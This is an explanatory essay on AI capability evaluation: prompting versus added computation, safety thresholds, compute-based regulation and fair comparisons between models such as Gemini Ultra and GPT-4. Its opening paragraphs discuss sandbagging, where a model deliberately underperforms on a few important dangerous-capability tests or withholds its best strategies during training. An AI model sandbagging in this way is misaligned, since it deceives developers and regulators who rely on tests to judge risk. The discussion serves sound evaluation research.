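A model might do worse in a test than in use because it deliberately underperforms (which researchers call sandbagging), avoids harmful tasks, or imitates how an ordinary person would respond instead of using its full ability. Developers often deal with this by prompting a version trained to help with any request. Such training should remove a general reluctance to do harmful tasks, because the reluctance would also appear during training. But a model that sandbags only on a few important tests might never do so during training, so a developer who relies on prompting needs separate evidence that the model isn't sandbagging. One possible sign of sandbagging is a score well below the trend of earlier models.

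Fine-tuning on the dangerous task can support a stronger claim, but only if the model also underperforms on the training examples and the training penalises it for doing so. Suppose a developer trains a model on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others. If the model holds back only on one of the test tasks, the training may not stop it from doing so. The developer could make the two sets more alike, but that might teach the model the ability instead of revealing it.

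The quality of the training signal also limits what fine-tuning can show. Human demonstrations can't bring out a method that people don't use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants, so training them to copy people could make them worse. Reinforcement learning doesn't depend on demonstrations, but it can reward only what the model tries, and a sandbagging model could avoid trying its best strategies.

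Experiments with password-locked models give some reassurance, since fine-tuning on a few correct solutions was often enough to recover a hidden ability. But those experiments tested for hidden abilities that the model could use with the same number of tokens. Even perfect fine-tuning would not show what the model could do with a hundred times as many tokens.

### Does the explanation matter if the harm is the same?

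One view is that the distinction between revealed ability and added computation doesn't matter for safety. An attack that shuts down a hospital's computers does the same harm whether the attacker's model needed a clever prompt or a long run. On this view, any performance that a user can reach should count toward a threshold. OpenAI's approach to testing fits this view, since it treats settings, scaffolding and fine-tuning as different routes to the same result.

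The opposing view is that the explanation affects who can cause harm and when. Once someone publishes a prompt that reveals an ability, everyone with access to the model can use it at almost no cost. A gain from added computation must be paid for each time, though the price tends to fall over the years. McFadyen and colleagues make the related point that results at high budgets show what well-resourced actors could achieve, while results at low budgets show how accessible an ability is.

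Suppose a company sets its threshold at 60% on a hacking test. Models A and B both score 40% with the standard budget of 1 million tokens, which costs $10. Someone later discovers that adding one sentence to the prompt raises A's score to 62% without using more tokens. No prompt raises B's score, but it gains 11 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, so it reaches 51% with 10 million and 62% with 100 million.

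| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to pass | One sentence | 100 times as many tokens |
| Cost per run | $10 | $1,000 |
| Cost of 1,000 runs | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Who can do it immediately | Anyone who knows the sentence | Anyone who can pay $1,000 per run |
| When a passing run costs $10 | As soon as the sentence is public | In 2 years if prices fall tenfold a year, or nearly 7 if they halve |

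A criminal group could afford to use B against one valuable target but might not be able to afford thousands of attempts against small businesses, while both would be cheap with A. A government could use either model immediately, so B's higher price offers little protection against the most capable attackers.

The two models also need different safety margins. A company that treats any score above 50% as a warning would miss both, because each scored 40%. If it also tested at ten times the standard token budget, it would catch Model B, which would score 51%. Model A would still score 40%, assuming extra tokens don't help it without the sentence. To catch Model A, the testers would have to try many more prompts or fine-tune it on some correct solutions.

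Testing again after six months wouldn't help much with A, since a useful prompt can spread in a day. It would help more with B, because the company could see how quickly the cost was falling and add safeguards before most criminals could afford it. But it would be too late to stop a wealthy attacker who was ready to pay on the day of release.

The company also has more control over B after release, as long as the weights are secure. It can limit how many tokens each customer uses on hacking tasks, or look more closely at customers who use a lot. An attacker could divide the work among several accounts, but would still have to pay for it. Blocking A's sentence would probably achieve less, because a different wording might work just as well.

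The frameworks already give cost some weight. One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk is that the harm wasn't already possible at the same scale, for the same actor or at the same cost. Its High threshold for biological weapons is about helping novices. Under Anthropic's current policy, a model meets the threshold for automated research if it can replace all the company's researchers at competitive costs, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. A model that could do this only at a hundred times the cost wouldn't qualify this way, although the threshold also covers a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

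The idle-distinction view is wrong about many thresholds, but the opposing view relies too much on whether an ability was revealed or added to predict the resources needed to reach it. When He and colleagues got Llama to reason by changing its internal activity, its average answer grew by only 66 tokens, so the added computation was very small. A revealed ability isn't always available to everyone, because bringing it out may require fine-tuning, which takes access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service. A threshold decision depends on the resources needed to reach the ability and on who has them, and testers can measure those resources without settling how much of the gain came from ability the model already had.

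An expensive ability can also become cheap suddenly. Someone could pay for a few hundred of B's long runs, keep the successful solutions and train the model on them. If the training works, the model may solve similar problems with far fewer tokens. A margin based on the gradual fall in token prices wouldn't allow for this.

### Expressing every gain as training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues tried to measure all such improvements on one scale. They defined a method's compute-equivalent gain as the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement without the method. If a prompt raises a model's score from 40% to 55%, and a model trained with eight times as much computation scores 55% without the prompt, the gain is 8.

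They used published results to estimate this for prompting, tools, scaffolding, fine-tuning and methods for choosing among several answers. Most of these were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some more than a twentyfold increase. On these estimates, a single method discovered after release could use up a sixfold buffer like the one in Anthropic's first policy.

Compute-equivalent gain helped show that a margin had to allow for more than the next training run. But a single number leaves out the difference between A and B. If the two models had the same relationship between training computation and score, the sentence and the hundredfold budget would have the same compute-equivalent gain, because both raise the score from 40% to 62%. The gain also depends on the task, since "Let's think step by step" helped far more on MultiArith than on one-step sums.

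Anthropic didn't use the measure to set its own margin. Its 2025 policy linked to the paper as a list of possible improvements, but set the margin at six months of calendar time because, it said, no metric could yet estimate their effect more precisely. Newer proposals report computation or spending directly instead of converting it. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability as a function of the computation used to answer, especially when the results matter for safety or policy. METR's expenditure horizon goes further by comparing the agent's cost with that of human labour.

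### Laws that count training but not answers

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But to decide which models to cover, lawmakers have relied heavily on the amount of computation used in training, which is easier to measure than ability.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Both totals include fine-tuning by the developer, but not the computation later used to answer users. Under the EU's rules, generating tokens counts towards the total when a developer does it to produce training data,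 but not when a customer does it to solve a problem.

Thresholds based on training computation can therefore miss models like B. If MIRI's estimate holds, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, well below the EU's threshold, could match one trained with 10²⁵ by using about 25 times as much computation per answer. A much smaller model might not catch up however much computation it used, because the gains eventually level off.

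In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued more broadly that thresholds based on training will no longer work as a way to govern AI if developers rely increasingly on computation at the time of use. But the same change would have some advantages for safety. Published or stolen weights would be less dangerous, because using their full ability would also require a lot of expensive hardware. The first systems to match human workers might have less immediate effect, because they would cost so much to run.

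Ord's conclusions are less clear for computation that developers use on long runs during training. A developer can use such runs to find good answers, train the next model to produce them quickly, and repeat the process. The resulting model would be cheap to use, so a high price would no longer offer protection. Legal totals can at least include this computation, since it happens before release.

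Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend these thresholds as a first filter in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A developer can estimate training computation before a model exists, and regulators can use it to decide which models need closer examination. They don't think training computation alone should determine which safeguards a model needs. The EU's rules partly follow this approach, because the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. SB 53 defines a frontier model by training computation alone, although a state agency has to review the definition every year from 2027.

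Adding the computation used for answers to the legal total would be difficult, because the developer doesn't know in advance how much people will use the model, and a popular model could pass any limit by answering billions of simple questions. The amount of computation allowed for a single task is more relevant to what the model can do. A regulator could therefore leave the training threshold as it is and require developers of models somewhat below it to report test results at several per-task computing budgets, including one as large as a serious attacker could afford.

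## Consequences for comparing models

In December 2023, Google announced Gemini Ultra, then its largest model. *Introducing Gemini*, by Pichai and Hassabis, reported that the model scored 90.0% on MMLU and called it the first to outperform human experts on that exam. On its website, Google listed this score next to 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, the previous record holder, and noted in a footnote that the prompting techniques differed. GPT-4 had seen five solved examples and answered directly, while Gemini had written 32 chains of thought for each question.

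Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), also compares the models on more equal terms. The last row below adds a score that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, published a few days after the announcement.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 points |
| One direct answer, greedy decoding | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| Most common answer from 32 chains of thought | 85.0% | About 87.3% | GPT-4 by about 2.3 |
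| Google's routing method, with 32 chains of thought | 90.04% | 87.29% | Gemini by 2.75 |
| Best published score for each | 90.04% | 90.10% | GPT-4 by 0.06 |

The routing method takes the most common of the 32 answers if enough of them agree. Otherwise it uses the model's direct answer, given without a chain of thought. Google set the required level of agreement separately for each model. Routing needs only one more answer per question than simple voting, yet it raised Gemini's score by 5 points over voting and GPT-4's by almost nothing. Most of Gemini's gain therefore depended on the rule for choosing an answer, not on the extra computation alone. When the 32 answers disagreed, as they presumably did on many difficult questions, the method discarded them and used the direct answer, although Pichai and Hassabis wrote that the approach let Gemini "think more carefully before answering difficult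 questions".

Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* (2023) applied Medprompt, a strategy for medical questions that combines the answers from several calls to a model. GPT-4 scored 89.1% with five calls per question and 89.56% with 20. An extended version of Medprompt, which added simpler prompts and used GPT-4's confidence in each candidate to help choose the final answer, scored 90.10%. That was about eight questions ahead of Gemini on a test of roughly 14,000. Microsoft used a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, so some of the improvement over OpenAI's 86.4% may come from newer weights.

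### Five rules for a comparison

These rankings measure different things, and none of them is wrong. Each rule for comparing models also depends on an assumption about why prompts raise scores.

| Rule | What it measures | What it assumes if the aim is to compare ability |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt for all | Results for a user who doesn't adapt the prompt | The prompt reveals about the same share of each model's ability |
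| Best known prompt for each | Results for an expert user | Gains are revealed ability, so the model deserves the credit |
| Matched token budgets | Results from the same amount of text | Gains are mainly added computation, and tokens are a fair measure of it |
| Matched cost | Results for the same money | Gains come from computation or extra attempts, which anyone can buy |
| Whole curve | Results at every budget | Added computation is the main thing that varies, and the prompt suits each model equally well |

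HELM, a public ranking from Stanford University, usually gives every model the same prompt. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks with HELM's prompt and four alternatives. With the best prompt for each model, scores rose by about 6 points on average and the ranking changed on five benchmarks. Some of these ranking changes could be due to chance. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, OpenAI's o3 Mini went from 0.8 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 2.2 points behind, but each score had a margin of error of about 3 points.

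Most of the improvement came from asking for a chain of thought, which raised the average from 61.4% to 66.2%. Automated searches for better instructions and examples added only another 0.1 points. o3 Mini gained least, and it was the only one of the six models that the researchers ran in a reasoning mode. All six had received the same HELM prompt, but o3 Mini probably used more computation than the others because it reasons even without being told to.

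A fixed prompt can also favour an older kind of model. *From Medprompt to o1* reports that solved examples, a standard part of prompts for GPT-4, made OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview perform worse. Choosing the best prompt for each model avoids this, but the more prompts testers try, the higher the best score will be through luck alone. Aali and colleagues tuned their prompts on separate questions, which reduces the problem, but they still picked each model's highest score from the final results.

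Giving every model the same token limit can also change the ranking, depending on the limit. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested four open models at the same output limits, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6% with 256 tokens. With 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS scored 92.3%, 12 points ahead of the next-best model. An answer that hit the limit counted as wrong, so low limits favoured models that write briefly. Even at 4,096 tokens, the limit cut off 60% of Qwen-3 32B's answers to graduate-level science questions.

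Models differ in how much arithmetic they do per token, so equal numbers of tokens don't mean equal computation. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) counts arithmetic operations instead of tokens. It found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, were more accurate than other models that used similar amounts of computation.

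Users often care more about price. *Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models is Shaped by Human Language* (2026) reports what it cost to run 17 models on a chemistry task, ranking the shapes a molecule can take. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.66 for $103, while Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.34 for $26. The paper warns that such figures don't show what a model would gain from a larger reasoning budget. To compare the two at equal cost, a tester would have to let Gemini reason for longer, or run it about four times and choose among its answers. Prices also change, so a ranking by cost can change while the models stay the same.

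McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models over a wide range of matched budgets. This takes far more compute than a single test, but if two models' curves cross, as those of Llama and GPT-OSS did, it shows the budget at which the lead changes. If one model's curve is lower at every budget, the cause may still be a prompt that suits it badly.

### Harding and Sharadin's procedure

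HELM's designers avoided "model-specific incantations", arguing that prompts are part of a user's behaviour. Harding and Sharadin reply that this confuses what a model can do with what its users can do. They argue that the same prompt may hold back one model more than another, so testers should adapt the conditions to each model. Extending their procedure for testing a single model, they propose that testers try several prompts and sampling methods on each model, discard outputs that weren't attempts at the task, and compare the models under the conditions in which each did best. To compare models for use in a particular product, testers should vary only what can change in that product.

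On MMLU, this procedure rules out Google's headline comparison, because GPT-4 didn't perform its best with five solved examples. The answers given with the other methods would probably count as attempts, since they depended on the questions, although a full test would also have to check for memorised answers. The comparison is therefore between 90.04% and 90.10%, which is a tie.

That result depends on how hard people had looked for good prompts. Microsoft's team spent a couple of days on GPT-4 and used confidence scores that the public couldn't get at the time. Few outsiders could do the same for Gemini Ultra, because Google had not yet released it widely. Gemini Ultra's best published score may therefore have been further below its limit than GPT-4's. The procedure tends to favour whichever model's prompts people have worked on more.

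The result also depends on what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin generally treat the software around a model as background conditions, so their approach would allow both Medprompt and Google's routing method. A tester who counted both as new systems would exclude them, and GPT-4 would win by about 2 points. If the tester excluded only Medprompt, Gemini would win by 2.75 points.

The procedure also doesn't limit computation, so a model could win because its testers gave it a thousand attempts per question. This mattered less for the two best MMLU scores, which used similar numbers of calls per question (33 for Gemini and, according to Microsoft's chart, 31 for GPT-4). Testers could fix this by searching for each model's best conditions within a stated limit on computation.

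### Demanding formats hurt smaller models more

A fixed prompt would matter less if it lowered every model's score equally. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested this on 13 open base models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, giving each task in an easier and a more demanding format. For grammar and for predicting the last word of a passage, they read the model's probabilities in the easier format and asked it a question in the more demanding one, as in Hu and Levy's earlier experiments. For two kinds of reasoning problem, the model either chose from a list of answers, which was the easier format, or wrote the answer out.

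The demanding formats generally produced lower scores, and smaller models tended to lose more. For the tasks with right and wrong answers, Hu and Frank measured the loss in log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of correct answers. Suppose a small model scores 80% in the easier format and 50% in the demanding one, while a large model scores 95% and 90%. The small model loses 1.4 in log odds and the large one 0.75. A tester who used only the demanding format would find a gap of 40 percentage points between the models, compared with 15 in the easier format.

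Model size had a statistically significant effect on the gap for grammar, word prediction and completing patterns of digits. The effect wasn't significant for trick questions, such as how much a coat costs if a coat and a chair cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more. The gap also stayed fairly flat in the Pythia models on three of the four tasks. Hu and Frank also tested ten versions of OLMo 7B saved at different points in its training, and the model's abilities showed up earlier with the easier formats.

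The grammar and word-prediction results are good evidence that the model already had the ability, because reading off a probability gives it no extra steps in which to reason. The results for reasoning problems are weaker evidence, since a model that chooses from a list can guess the right answer.

The gap between two models can depend on the prompt. Aali and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B led Qwen3 4B on MMLU-Pro by 64.7% to 44.9% with HELM's prompt, but the two scored 68.5% and 68.6% when each had its best prompt. Qwen's improvement came mostly from using a chain of thought, so added computation may have mattered as much as revealed ability.

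A fixed test can also make the gap between two models look too small. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best prompts widened o3 Mini's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 0.6 points to 4.3. Small token budgets can also hide the lead of newer models, which often gain more from larger budgets.

### Old models and missing settings

Readers can allow for these effects only if they know which model the researchers tested and how they tested it. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, programming, education, science and other fields. They used Epoch AI's capabilities index, which sets GPT-5 at 150, to compare the best model in each paper with the best one available when that paper's researchers ran their tests.

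The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best available one. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. Its exact size is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text reported when the tests took place. For the others, the researchers assumed a test date 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The typical model was behind the best available one under every assumption the researchers tried.

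Papers often omitted their settings too. Among papers on models that can reason before answering, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts reported whether reasoning was on. Only 5.6% of full texts on models that can use tools reported whether the models had any. The audit is therefore better evidence of how often researchers left out their settings than of how often those settings were weak.

Even so, Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. In fields where they expected a comparison with people, 8.9% of papers had three problems at once: a model at least 12 points behind, weak or unreported settings, and a general conclusion about AI without a human comparison. The audit doesn't show that these conclusions were false, because nobody repeated the experiments with better models.

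### What a published score should include

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist of 13 items, with three at its core: the exact model version, the kind of capability the paper makes claims about, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that these three would take about two sentences. That would tell a reader which system the researchers tested, but not why a new method raised its score. Five further details would help to separate the explanations:

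- **Prompt:** the full text, including any solved examples, shows what information the testers supplied.
- **Tokens spent:** the average per question, including hidden reasoning, shows how much computation each method added.
- **Number of samples:** this includes repeated submissions within one run, and shows how many chances the model had.
- **Selection rule:** a majority vote needs no knowledge of the right answer, while counting a success if any sample is correct does.
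- **Feedback:** test results, error messages or a simple "incorrect" can all supply information during the run.

These details are most useful when testers also report scores with one of them changed at a time. Google did this in its Gemini report for the number of samples and the selection rule. Voting over 32 chains of thought gained Gemini only 1 point over a direct answer, and routing gained another 5. When two prompts are tested with the same number of tokens and samples, the same selection rule and the same feedback, and neither contains useful information about the task, any difference in their scores most likely comes from one prompt revealing more of the model's existing ability.
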